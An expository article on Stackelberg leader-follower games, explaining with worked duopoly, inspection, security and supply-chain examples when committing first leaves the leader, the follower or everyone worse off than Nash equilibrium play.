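# When Stackelberg leader-follower equilibria do worse than Nash equilibria

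## Leader-follower games and what it means to do worse than Nash

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one party commits to a course of action and another sees that commitment before choosing its own. Economists use the model for a firm that sets its output before a rival does, and computer scientists use it for a security force that fixes its patrols while possible attackers watch. The textbook result is that the leader does better than it would if both parties chose at the same time. That result is correct under its assumptions, but some of them are demanding, and it covers only the leader. Depending on the game, leadership can leave the leader, the follower, the two together, or every player worse off than simultaneous choice would.

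The model comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (von Stackelberg, 2011). He was reworking older theories of markets with two sellers. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) reports that he concluded theory could not in general settle which seller would lead. The economist Eric Maskin credits him with anticipating by many years how game theorists now solve sequential games.

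### Replies and equilibria

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on what all of them choose. In a two-player game, u₁(s₁, s₂) and u₂(s₁, s₂) are the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when player 1 chooses s₁ and player 2 chooses s₂. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. It serves here as the prediction for simultaneous play, in which neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Two firms that write down their plans a week apart are still playing simultaneously if neither has seen the other's plan.

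When player 1 leads, it commits to a strategy s₁, and the follower plays its best reply, b(s₁). The leader anticipates this reply, so in a Stackelberg equilibrium it chooses the s₁ that maximizes u₁(s₁, b(s₁)). In simultaneous play, player 1 has to take the other player's choice as given, but as leader it can count on that choice changing with its own.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the difference with a small game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

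| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In simultaneous play, the leader does better with Up whichever column the follower picks. The follower can work this out and picks Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower's best reply becomes Right, and the leader gets 2 while the follower still gets 1. Announcing Down without commitment would achieve nothing, because the leader could gain 1 by switching back to Up, and a follower who understood this would still choose Left.

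Committing to one definite action in this way is called pure commitment. Under mixed commitment, the leader commits to a lottery over actions, and the follower sees the probabilities but not the draw. In the same game, a leader who commits to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49 still makes Right the better column for the follower, and gets 2.49 on average. By moving the odds towards one half each, the leader can bring its average payoff as close to 2.5 as it likes, while the follower's falls towards 0.5, half of what it got in simultaneous play. Pure commitment did not reduce the follower's payoff, so the harm comes from the leader's stronger power to commit to a lottery.

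The Stackelberg equilibrium is itself a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. It is also subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan remains a best reply at every point the game could reach. "Worse than Nash" therefore compares sequential play, where one player leads, with simultaneous play under the same payoffs. If simultaneous play has several Nash equilibria, the one used for comparison must also be specified.

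### Two firms and one price

Two firms sell the same good and have no costs. If they produce q₁ and q₂, every unit sells at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, solves this duopoly for any straight-line demand and any constant unit cost. Here, the highest price buyers would pay exceeds the unit cost by 12.

Firm 2's profit is q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2, so each extra unit from firm 1 makes firm 2 cut back by half a unit. Firm 1's best reply has the same form. When the firms choose simultaneously, both conditions must hold, and the only solution is 4 units each. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838.

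If firm 1 leads, it can put firm 2's reply into its own profit:

q₁(12 − q₁ − (12 − q₁)/2) = ½ q₁(12 − q₁).

The leader's profit is largest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 responds by producing 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

| | Simultaneous play | Firm 1 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Output of firm 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Output of firm 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Price | 4 | 3 |
| Profit of firm 1 | 16 | 18 |
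| Profit of firm 2 | 16 | 9 |
| Total profit | 32 | 27 |
| Consumers' gain | 32 | 40.5 |

The last row is consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers were willing to pay for the units they bought and what they paid.

Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would like to produce fewer than its 6. Its best reply to 3 is 4.5, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. But if the follower knows that the leader can revise its output, the leader loses its advantage. Osborne adds a third stage in which firm 1, the leader, may choose its output again after firm 2 has moved. Firm 1's first announcement then has no force, and firm 2 is in effect the leader. Firm 2 produces 6 units and firm 1 produces 3, for a profit of 9. That is half the 18 firm 1 earns when it can't revise its output, and well below the 16 it earns in simultaneous play. The leader's advantage therefore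 depends on its being unable to change its output later, even though it will want to.

The leader's advantage is also modest. Van Damme and Hurkens give the profits for firms whose unit costs may differ. Let aᵢ be the highest price buyers would pay minus firm i's unit cost. Firm i earns (2aᵢ − aⱼ)²/8 as leader and (2aᵢ − aⱼ)²/9 in simultaneous play, so leading raises its profit by one eighth whatever the two costs are, as long as the follower stays in the market. As follower it earns (3aᵢ − 2aⱼ)²/16, which with equal costs is about 44% less than in simultaneous play.

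### Four meanings of "worse"

The leader in the duopoly does better than in simultaneous play, but leadership can also harm the leader. In simultaneous rock-paper-scissors, each player picks the three moves with equal odds and breaks even on average. With pure commitment, the leader must commit to a single move and reveal it, so a leader who commits to Rock will meet Paper and lose every time. Conitzer points out that committing to the equal-odds mix instead does no harm. The leader does worse than Nash here because it cannot commit to its own Nash strategy.

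In the duopoly, the follower earns 9 instead of the 16 it would earn in simultaneous play. It earns less despite knowing more, because the leader knows that the follower will see its choice before replying. A lecture on this model (Open Yale Courses, 2008) draws the same lesson and attributes the first-mover's advantage to commitment and information rather than to timing itself. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) compares the two roles in games where the players are interchangeable, simultaneous play has a single symmetric equilibrium, and the payoff of a player who always gives its best reply either only rises or only falls as the other's choice increases. In such games, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play, so it cannot gain a little while the leader gains more. The duopoly above is an example of the second case.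 In the first case, if the leader does no worse than in simultaneous play, both players prefer having a leader, and each would rather be the follower.

The third comparison is of totals, and whether having a leader improves on Nash depends on whether consumers are counted. The two firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27, because the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7. Consumers gain 8.5 from the lower price, so the total for firms and consumers rises from 64 to 67.5.

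Whether joint profit rises or falls also depends on the details of the game. Suppose that any firm that produces must also pay a fixed cost of 4, a variant that Osborne sets as an exercise. In simultaneous play, each firm still produces 4 units, but now earns a profit of 12. The leader's best commitment becomes 8 units, at which the follower can at best break even and stays out. The leader then earns 28, while the follower's profit falls from 12 to zero. Joint profit rises from 24 to 28 because only one firm pays the fixed cost, and consumers still face a price of 4.

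Last, an outcome can be worse for everyone, with each player getting less than in the Nash equilibrium. This is a much stronger claim than a fall in the total, and the duopoly solved above does not meet it, since the leader gains. If both firms tried to lead and each produced 6, the price would be zero and neither would earn anything, but this would be a breakdown of the leader-follower arrangement, not its equilibrium. Suppose there is one follower, the leader's commitment is binding and fully visible to the follower, the follower has a single best reply to every strategy the leader can commit to, and those strategies include the leader's Nash strategy. The leader can then get its Nash payoff by committing to its Nash strategy (the next section gives the argument). Rock-paper-scissors with pure commitment fails the last condition, because the Nash strategy is a lottery. Since the leader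 is one of the players, a leader-follower equilibrium can be worse for everyone only if at least one of these conditions fails.

### What the model assumes

The duopoly's 18 and 9 depend on five assumptions, and the example gives an idea of what each is worth.

- The leader's move is binding. Conitzer calls for an absolute commitment, one from which the leader cannot backtrack. Building a factory of a certain size may come close to this, while a press release about planned output does not.

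- The follower sees the move correctly and in time. If the news never reaches firm 2 and it produces its usual 4 against the leader's 6, the price is 2 and the profits are 12 and 8, both below 16.

- The leader knows the follower's payoffs, because it needs them to predict the reply. Suppose that firm 1 wrongly believes firm 2 to have a unit cost of 4. It will then produce 8, expecting to have the market to itself. Firm 2, which in truth has no costs, answers with 2, and the leader earns 16, no more than it would have had without leading. "Payoffs" must also cover whatever the follower cares about besides profit. A follower that resents the leader's 6 and produces 4 instead of 3 gives up only 1 of its own profit and takes 6 from the leader, which makes retaliation cheap.

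- Both players agree on who leads. Van Damme and Hurkens take up an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling: if committing pays for the only player able to do it, every player will try, and the attempts may collide. In the duopoly each firm would rather lead than follow, so the payoffs alone do not sort the two firms into roles.

- When the follower has several best replies, the players know which one it will choose. In the plain duopoly the question never arises, as there is one best reply to each output. In the version with a fixed cost of 4 it does. Facing 8 units, the follower earns exactly zero whether it stays out or produces 2. If it stays out, the leader earns 28, and if it produces 2, the leader earns 12, which is just its profit in simultaneous play. The usual convention, known as the optimistic one, has the follower settle ties in the leader's favour; the pessimistic convention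 has it settle them against the leader. Here the choice hardly matters, since the leader can produce slightly more than 8 and make staying out strictly better for the follower. Where no such small adjustment exists, the convention can decide whether leadership pays.

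## Theorems on when a leader cannot lose, and the cases they leave out

The basic theorem about leadership relies on the leader's ability to choose its Nash strategy. In *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (1973), Simaan and Cruz used this to show that a leader does no worse than in a Nash equilibrium when the follower has a single best reply to every commitment. Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder also give the result in their textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*. The proof breaks down if the leader cannot commit to a mixed strategy, if there are several followers, or if a follower has several best replies.

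### The argument for unique replies

Let (s₁*, s₂*) be any Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play. By definition, s₂* is a best reply to s₁*. If the follower has only one best reply to s₁*, that reply must be s₂*, so b(s₁*) = s₂*. A leader that commits to s₁* therefore gets exactly its Nash payoff, and its best commitment cannot give it less:

max u₁(s₁, b(s₁)) ≥ u₁(s₁*, b(s₁*)) = u₁(s₁*, s₂*).

The argument works for every Nash equilibrium, so the leader gets at least as much as in the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader. Therefore, under these conditions, no Stackelberg equilibrium can be worse for everyone than a Nash equilibrium.

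The proof does not depend on the shape of the payoffs. A strategy can be a number, a lottery or a ten-year plan, as long as the leader commits to all of it and the follower sees it correctly. Committing to only part of a plan is not enough. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) cite an example from Simaan and Cruz in which a leader who moves first at each stage, without committing to its later moves, need not do better than in simultaneous play.

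When payoffs are smooth, calculus shows whether the leader strictly gains. If the leader changes its commitment slightly, its payoff changes at the rate

∂u₁/∂s₁ + (∂u₁/∂s₂) · b′(s₁).

At an interior Nash equilibrium the first term is zero, because the leader is already making its best reply. The second term is the effect of the follower's response on the leader's payoff. Unless it is also zero, the leader can do better than Nash by changing its action slightly in one direction or the other. In the duopoly with price 12 − q₁ − q₂, firm 1 sells 4 units at the Cournot equilibrium, so each unit that firm 2 adds lowers the price by 1 and firm 1's profit by 4. Firm 2 cuts back by half a unit for each unit firm 1 adds, so firm 1's profit initially rises at a rate of 2 per unit as it increases output from the Cournot level.

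The size of the leader's gain varies enormously between games. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, studied a contest in which two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields, and each wins a share of a battlefield's value equal to its share of the spending there. At one ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's, the leader's best commitment is its Nash strategy, so leading gains it nothing. At other ratios it gains, and across all such games its payoff can be arbitrarily many times its Nash payoff. In some cases above the critical ratio, the follower gains too.

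### Mixed commitment with one follower

The short proof does not cover games in which the Nash strategies are mixed, even if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. A player randomizes between two actions only if both give it the same expected payoff. So in a mixed equilibrium the follower normally has several best replies to the leader's strategy, and it need not choose the one it would have played if both players had moved simultaneously.

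von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended the result to these games. The idea is that the leader's Nash payoff is an average over the actions that the follower mixes. At least one of those actions must give the leader as much as the average or more. The leader can usually shift its own probabilities very slightly so that this action becomes the follower's only best reply. The shift costs the leader as little as it likes, so it can secure its Nash payoff or come as close to it as it wants, and often it does much better.

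Their inspection game shows how much better a leader can do. An inspector decides whether to inspect, and the other party decides whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. The inspector's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

If the inspector inspects with probability p, cheating gives the other party an average payoff of 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, while complying gives zero. The two are equal at p = 1/10. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the other party cheats with probability 1/5. These probabilities form the only Nash equilibrium, in which the inspector gets −2 and the other party gets 0.

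Now suppose the inspector leads and commits to inspecting slightly more than one time in ten. Cheating then has a negative expected payoff, so the other party complies. The inspector loses only 1 per inspection, and its payoff rises from −2 to about −1/10. In the equilibrium, it inspects exactly one time in ten, and the other party complies despite being indifferent. The inspector behaves as it does in simultaneous play, so its whole gain comes from the change in the other party's reply. The other party still gets 0. In simultaneous play, the other party could not settle on always complying, because the inspector would then stop inspecting.

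The general theorem concerns all subgame perfect equilibria of a game with finitely many actions, one leader and one follower, where the leader can commit to any lottery. The leader's payoffs in these equilibria fill an interval [L, H]. If l is its lowest Nash payoff in simultaneous play and h its highest, then

L ≥ l and H ≥ h.

H is also at least as high as the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player. In most games L equals H, and the leader then gets at least as much as in every Nash equilibrium. L and H can differ only if the payoff table contains certain exact ties. L may then fall below some of the leader's Nash payoffs, but never below all of them.

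In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) studied Nash equilibria in which both players use all their actions, in games without the troublesome ties. They showed that the leader can do strictly better than such an equilibrium unless its Nash strategy is also a maximin strategy, one with the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does. The inspector's Nash strategy is not maximin, because it yields −9.6 if the other party cheats, whereas inspecting every time never yields less than −6. If the Nash strategy is maximin, the leader may have nothing to gain, as in matching pennies, where choosing heads or tails with equal odds gives the same average payoff against either reply.

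The same authors showed that a leader neither gains nor loses by committing to a mixed strategy in weakly unilaterally competitive games. In these games, when a player changes its strategy and raises its own payoff, its opponent's payoff does not rise, and when the player's own payoff stays the same, so does its opponent's. Zero-sum games belong to this class. The leader's payoff in these games equals both its Nash payoff and its maximin payoff.

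### Leaders that can only commit to one action

The theorem fails if the leader has to commit to a single action. In the following game, the leader chooses T or B, the follower chooses L or R, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 10 | 3, 9 |

No pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium, because the leader wants to play T against L and B against R, while the follower wants to play R against T and L against B. To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose the leader plays T with probability p. The follower gets 10(1 − p) from L and p + 9(1 − p) from R, which are equal at p = 1/2, where each gives 5. If the follower plays L with probability q, the leader gets 1 + 3q from T and 3 − 3q from B, which are equal at q = 1/3, where each gives 2. In simultaneous play, the leader therefore gets 2 and the follower gets 5.

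Suppose the leader can commit only to a pure strategy. If it commits to T, the follower answers R and they get (1, 1). If it commits to B, the follower answers L and they get (0, 10). The leader therefore chooses T, and it loses half its Nash payoff while the follower loses four fifths. As in rock-paper-scissors, this happens only because the leader cannot commit to its Nash strategy, which here is a coin toss between T and B.

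If the leader can commit to the coin toss, it gets 2 again but no more, because equal odds on T and B give it exactly 2 whichever column the follower picks. Leonardos and Melolidakis excluded this maximin case. Neither column is better for the leader than the average, so the leader has no better reply to push the follower towards. The follower gets 5 again.

The harm also depends on which player leads. Suppose the column player commits first, again to a definite action. If it commits to L, the row player answers T and the column player gets 0. If it commits to R, the row player answers B, and the payoffs are 3 to the row player and 9 to the column player. The column player therefore chooses R, and both players do better than at Nash equilibrium, whereas both do worse when the row player leads.

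Restricting the leader to pure strategies matters only in some games. In the duopoly, the Nash strategy is pure, an output of 4 units, so the short proof applies. When a game has no pure Nash equilibrium, it matters whether the follower can learn the leader's odds without learning the draw. If a patrol repeats its lottery every night, observers may be able to estimate the odds, but a firm that builds a single factory reveals only the factory's location.

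Lotteries matter to a leader that can use them, even when the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis proved that, in games without exact ties, if a single action is the leader's best commitment, even compared with lotteries, then that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. So whenever the leader's best commitment in such a game beats every Nash equilibrium, it is a lottery. Conitzer's game, where a lottery did better than committing to Down, is an example.

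### Several followers

When there are two or more followers, the leader's commitment creates a game among them, and the natural prediction is that they play a Nash equilibrium of that game. If every commitment led to exactly one such equilibrium, the short proof would still hold. But there are often several, and some may be much worse for the leader than anything that could happen in simultaneous play.

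von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that their guarantee does not extend to three players. In their example, two followers form a team against the leader. The leader's Nash payoffs in simultaneous play are −4/5, −1 and −5/4. As leader it can end up with −5/2, twice the loss of its worst Nash equilibrium, because its commitment allows the followers to coordinate.

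A smaller game shows how this happens. A guard watches one of two doors, and two intruders each go to a door. They get in only if both go to the unwatched door, in which case the guard loses 4 and each intruder gains 4. Otherwise, everyone's payoff is 0. In one Nash equilibrium, all three choose a door at random with equal odds. The intruders get in a quarter of the time, so the guard's average payoff is −1. In the other equilibria, both intruders go to the watched door, and neither can gain by switching alone. The guard loses nothing in these equilibria, so the guard's worst Nash payoff is −1.

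If the guard leads by committing to equal odds, the intruders can both go to the left door and succeed half the time, which gives the guard an average payoff of −2. They could not keep to this plan in simultaneous play, because a guard that expected them at the left door would watch it, but a committed guard cannot respond to a pattern in their behaviour. If the guard favours one door, the intruders can both go to the other and succeed more than half the time. The guard can therefore secure at most −2 as leader if the intruders always find their best plan.

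A leader with one follower can avoid a loss by shifting its probabilities slightly, but this does not help the guard here. When both intruders go left, each would do strictly worse by switching alone, even if the guard changed its probabilities slightly. The intruders gain from the guard's leadership, so only the guard is worse off.

The followers' shared interest hurts the leader more than their number does. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that their result for weakly unilaterally competitive games extends to any number of players. In these games, for any given commitment, every equilibrium among the followers gives the leader the same payoff, which is the lowest that followers acting independently can impose. The guard's game is not in this class, because an intruder that improves its own payoff also improves its partner's.

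### Followers with several best replies

With a single follower, ties can also leave the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium if the leader cannot break them. In this game, the follower is indifferent between the columns whatever the leader does.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Simultaneous play has two Nash equilibria: Up and Left, which gives each player 5, and Down and Right, which gives each player 1. If the row player leads, the optimistic assumption is that the follower answers Up with Left, so the leader commits to Up and gets 5. The pessimistic assumption is that the follower answers Up with Right, which would give the leader nothing, so the leader commits to Down and both players get 1. In the pessimistic case, the leader has made its best commitment and the follower has made a best reply, but both do worse than in the better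 Nash equilibrium.

Randomizing does not help the leader here, because the two columns give the follower equal payoffs whatever odds the leader chooses. In the theorem's terms, L is 1 and H is 5. L is no lower than the lowest Nash payoff, as von Stengel and Zamir proved, but it is well below the highest. Whether this counts as a loss from leading therefore depends on which Nash equilibrium it is compared with.

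Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, proposed a way for the leader to choose when it does not know how the follower will settle ties. For each commitment s₁, let R(s₁) be the set of the follower's best replies. The leader then solves

max over s₁ of [ min over s₂ in R(s₁) of u₁(s₁, s₂) ].

In Leitmann's version, which uses costs, the strategy guarantees that the leader's cost will not exceed a certain level, whichever rational reply the follower makes. This guarantee is stronger than the maximin payoff because the leader ignores replies that would hurt the follower itself. In the inspection game, the leader can guarantee a payoff as close as it likes to −1/10 against a rational opponent, but only −6 against one that might reply in any way. Leitmann also applied the idea to one leader with many followers.

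Neither convention is fully satisfactory as a prediction. Leonardos and Melolidakis question whether a follower that cares only about its own payoff would be either kind or malicious towards the leader. They prefer to treat L as the value of leadership, because the leader can secure a payoff arbitrarily close to L without assuming either.

The optimistic convention is harder to defend with several followers, because the possible outcomes are no longer equally good for them. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which the leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers get nothing if their choices differ, and the leader's payoff is minus the sum of the followers' payoffs.

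| Leader's choice | Each follower's payoff if both choose 0 | Each follower's payoff if both choose 1 | Leader's payoff in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −4 or −6 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | −2 or −200 |

Both columns are equilibria between the followers, whichever number the leader chooses. An optimistic leader picks 1, expecting the followers to accept 1 each and leave it with −2. But the followers would much rather have 100 each, which they get by both choosing 1, and the leader then gets −200. A cautious leader picks 0 and is guaranteed at least −6. That is also the leader's lowest Nash payoff in simultaneous play, so the guarantee holds for a cautious leader in this game. The −200 results from a wrong forecast. It is not an equilibrium payoff of the leader-follower game, because a leader that foresaw the followers' choice would not have picked 1.

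Even a cautious leader can overestimate its payoff if it assumes that the followers optimize exactly. In a second example from Li and colleagues, two followers choose numbers a₁ and a₂, each zero or larger, and each follower gets a₁a₂ / ((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)). If either number is positive, the other follower always wants a larger one, so the only exact equilibrium has both at zero. A leader that expects this equilibrium chooses 2, for a payoff of 4. But if both followers choose very large numbers, each gets nearly the maximum of 1 and has almost nothing to gain by changing. If they stop there, the leader that chose 2 gets about zero. The most a leader can guarantee against such near-equilibria is 1, compared with 4 against exact equilibria. Li and colleagues therefore define the leader's value by allowing the followers small errors, taking the worst case for the leader, and then letting the permitted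 error shrink to zero.

*Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026) instead narrows the possible replies to those that are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of mutants cannot displace them. The leader faces a large population whose members play against one another, as a doctor faces a population of cancer cells. The leader may still be optimistic or pessimistic about which stable reply will emerge.

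His smallest example has two types of follower and a leader with only one action. Two followers of the second type each get 1 when they meet, and followers get 0 in every other meeting. The leader gets 1 if the whole population is of the first type and 0 if it is all of the second. A population entirely of the first type is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone mutant gets 0 like everyone else. It is not stable, because a few mutants would occasionally meet each other, do better than the rest and spread. An optimist who accepts any Nash equilibrium among the followers would predict a payoff of 1 for the leader, but the only stable response gives it 0. The difference is due entirely to the rule for selecting replies, since the leader has no choice to make.

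Ganzfried also applied the approach to a published model of cancer treatment in which a doctor sets the doses of two drugs and tumour cells evolve resistance. The patient's quality-of-life score was 0.616 in his solution and 0.598 in the earlier Stackelberg solution. This is weak evidence about stability itself, because the earlier model also required absent cell types to have zero growth. About 99% of the improvement comes from no longer lowering the patient's score for the resistance of a cell type that has died out.

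### What happens to the follower

None of these theorems guarantees the follower at least its Nash payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis point to a three-by-three game by von Stengel and Zamir in which the follower does better or worse than Nash depending on one number in the payoff table. In general, the follower is guaranteed only its maximin payoff, because a best reply to the leader's strategy never gives it less than it could have secured without seeing that strategy.

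Leonardos and Melolidakis found that, in games where each player has two actions and there are no exact ties, the follower ends up below its Nash payoff exactly when three conditions all hold.

- The leader has an action that it would never use in simultaneous play, because its other action is always better for it.
- Some lottery over the leader's two actions makes the follower indifferent between its own, and one of the follower's replies to that lottery gives the leader at least its Nash payoff.
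- The follower's maximin payoff is lower than its Nash payoff.

If the first two conditions fail, the leader can do no better than commit to a Nash strategy, and the follower gets what it would have got in some Nash equilibrium. Mixed commitment harmed the follower in Conitzer's game because that game meets all three conditions. Up is always better than Down for the leader. Playing each with equal probability makes the follower indifferent and can give the leader more than its Nash payoff. The follower's maximin payoff is 0.5, which is below its Nash payoff of 1.

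In other games, leadership helps the follower as much as the leader. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, each player receives that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for whoever named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. A player always gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculated that a leader should commit to naming 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability. The follower's best replies are then 97, 98 and 99, each earning it 98⅓ on average. The leader also gets 98⅓ if the follower picks 99, and it can make 99 the only best reply by changing the probabilities very slightly. Both players then get almost fifty times their Nash payoff.

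Fewer outcomes are possible in symmetric duopolies, where von Stengel showed that the follower gets either less than its Nash payoff or more than the leader. The reason is easiest to see when best replies vary continuously. Let c be the choice that both players make in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, and let f(x) be what a player earns from its best reply to the other player's choice x. Suppose that f rises with x.

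If the leader commits to some x below c, the follower earns f(x), which is less than its Nash payoff f(c). If the leader commits to some x above c, the follower earns more than f(c). Its reply y is then lower than x, because c is the only choice that is a best reply to itself. The leader earns at most f(y), the payoff from a best reply to y, and f(y) is less than f(x), so the follower earns more than the leader. When f falls with x, the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

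The quantity duopoly falls under the first outcome, because a firm's output always hurts its rival and the leader produces more than in simultaneous play. Price competition can produce the second. Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar goods, and each firm's sales are 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. In simultaneous play, both charge 4 and earn 32. A leader charges about 4.29, the follower responds with about 4.07, and the leader earns 32.1 while the follower earns 33.2. The leader gains by raising both prices slightly, and the follower gains more because it undercuts the leader. In an earlier version of his paper, von Stengel suggested that this pattern makes it hard to explain how one firm would come to lead, since both would want to go first or both would want to wait.

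## Solved models of supply chains, public goods and shared roads

In most models of supply chains, public goods and traffic, the leader makes a binding commitment that a single follower can see, and the follower has only one best reply. The leader therefore does at least as well as in Nash equilibrium, but the follower or consumers may be worse off, or the total payoff may be lower.

### One maker and one shop

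A maker sells a good to a shop, which sells it to the public. Neither firm has costs, and the public buys 1 − p units at a retail price of p. The maker picks a wholesale price w and the shop adds a markup m, so p = w + m. The maker earns w(1 − w − m) and the shop earns m(1 − w − m). Each firm adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other firm loses as a result, which economists call a double markup.

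In simultaneous play, the best replies are w = (1 − m)/2 and m = (1 − w)/2, so both firms choose 1/3. If the maker leads, it knows the shop will add (1 − w)/2. Its profit is then w(1 − w)/2, which is largest at w = 1/2.

| | Simultaneous play | Maker leads | One owner sets the retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | 1/3 | 1/2 | – |
| Shop's markup | 1/3 | 1/4 | – |
| Retail price | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
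| Maker's profit | 1/9 | 1/8 | – |
| Shop's profit | 1/9 | 1/16 | – |
| Joint profit | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Consumers' gain | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

When the maker leads, its profit rises by one eighth, while the shop's profit and consumer surplus each fall by about 44%. The firms' percentages match those in the quantity duopoly because the two games have the same payoffs, with w and m in place of the two outputs. Consumers lose here because the maker charges the shop more, which raises the retail price, whereas in the duopoly they gain because the leader produces more and the price falls.

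The comparison assumes that in simultaneous play the shop fixes a markup. If it fixed its retail price instead, the maker could raise the wholesale price to the retail price without losing a sale, and the shop would earn nothing. If the shop commits to its markup before the maker sets the wholesale price, the shop earns 1/8 and the maker 1/16. The retail price is again 3/4, so consumers pay the same whichever firm leads.

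A leading maker can do better still if it can hold down the shop's markup. Chiang, Chhajed and Hess (2002), in *Strategic Analysis of Dual-Channel Supply Chain Design*, describe a case where the maker charges $7.50 wholesale and the shop sells 12,500 units at $8.75. The maker then opens a direct sales channel that undercuts the shop, and lowers the wholesale price to $6.67. The shop responds by cutting its retail price to $8.00. Nobody buys direct, but the shop's sales rise to 20,000 units and its profit increases by 70%.

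These figures fit a straight-line demand that reaches zero at a price of $10 and a unit cost of $5. On those assumptions, the threat of direct sales raises the maker's profit from $31,250 to about $33,300 and the shop's from about $15,600 to $26,700. If the firms had moved simultaneously, with no direct channel, each would have earned about $27,800. The shop therefore recovers nearly all of what it lost by following, and consumers pay less than they would without a leader.

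A chain that competes with other chains may even benefit from the second markup. *Bargaining within the Supply Chain* compares chains in which the maker leads with chains that price as if the wholesale price equaled the cost of production. When competition between chains is intense, having the maker lead is better for the chain's joint profit, plausibly because high wholesale prices keep the shops from undercutting each other as much.

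### Two makers and a common retailer

Choi (1991), in *Price Competition in a Channel Structure with a Common Retailer*, studied two competing manufacturers who sell through the same retailer. He compared simultaneous play with leadership by the manufacturers and leadership by the retailer. He concluded that, with linear demand, all members of the channel and the consumers are "better off when no one dominates the market".

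Taken literally, this claim conflicts with the theorem on unique replies. A leading retailer can always commit to its Nash markups, and if the makers have only one equilibrium reply, the retailer then gets its Nash profit. A small linear model shows how much of the claim can hold. Suppose each brand's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and all costs are zero.

In simultaneous play, a maker's best wholesale price equals its sales, q. The retailer's best markup is 2q, because half the buyers who leave one brand switch to the other, which the retailer also sells. The retail price is then 3q, so q = 1 − 3q/2, which gives q = 0.4.

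If the makers lead, the retailer passes on half of any rise in a wholesale price. The makers set their wholesale prices simultaneously, and each chooses 2/3. If the retailer leads with a markup of m on both brands, the makers respond with wholesale prices of (2 − m)/3, and the retailer's best markup is 1.

| | Makers lead | Simultaneous play | Retailer leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
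| Retailer's markup | 0.667 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Retail price | 1.333 | 1.2 | 1.333 |
| Profit of each maker | 0.222 | 0.16 | 0.111 |
| Retailer's profit | 0.444 | 0.64 | 0.667 |
| Total profit | 0.889 | 0.96 | 0.889 |

Total profit is highest and the retail price lowest when all the firms move simultaneously. Each firm also earns more this way than as a follower. But compared with simultaneous play, leading raises each maker's profit by 39% and the retailer's by 4%. Choi's claim therefore holds here for consumers, for the channel as a whole and for any firm that would otherwise follow, but not for a firm that would otherwise lead.

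This holds however strongly the brands compete. If the rival's price enters demand with a weight of θ instead of one half, where θ is at least 0 and below 1, each maker earns 1/(2(2 − θ)²) when the makers lead, which is always more than the 1/(3 − θ)² it earns in simultaneous play. The theorem does not guarantee this gain, because the two makers lead together and could have competed it away. The retailer also always gains from leading. Its profit as leader is (3 − θ)²/(4(2 − θ)) times its profit in simultaneous play, a ratio that falls toward 1 as θ approaches 1.

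Choi stressed that some of his results depend critically on the form of the demand function. With linear demand, for example, everyone's profits rise as the brands become more alike, a result he called counterintuitive. The model above has the same property because a higher θ makes the brands closer substitutes but also increases total sales at any given pair of prices.

Leadership hurts consumers in these models because the leader controls only one of the two margins. *Leadership, Dominance, and Preeminence in a Channel Structure with a Common Retailer* (2018) also considers leaders that control both the wholesale and the retail price. These leaders gain significantly, and consumers benefit from low retail prices. A weak manufacturer also benefits when its rival controls both prices.

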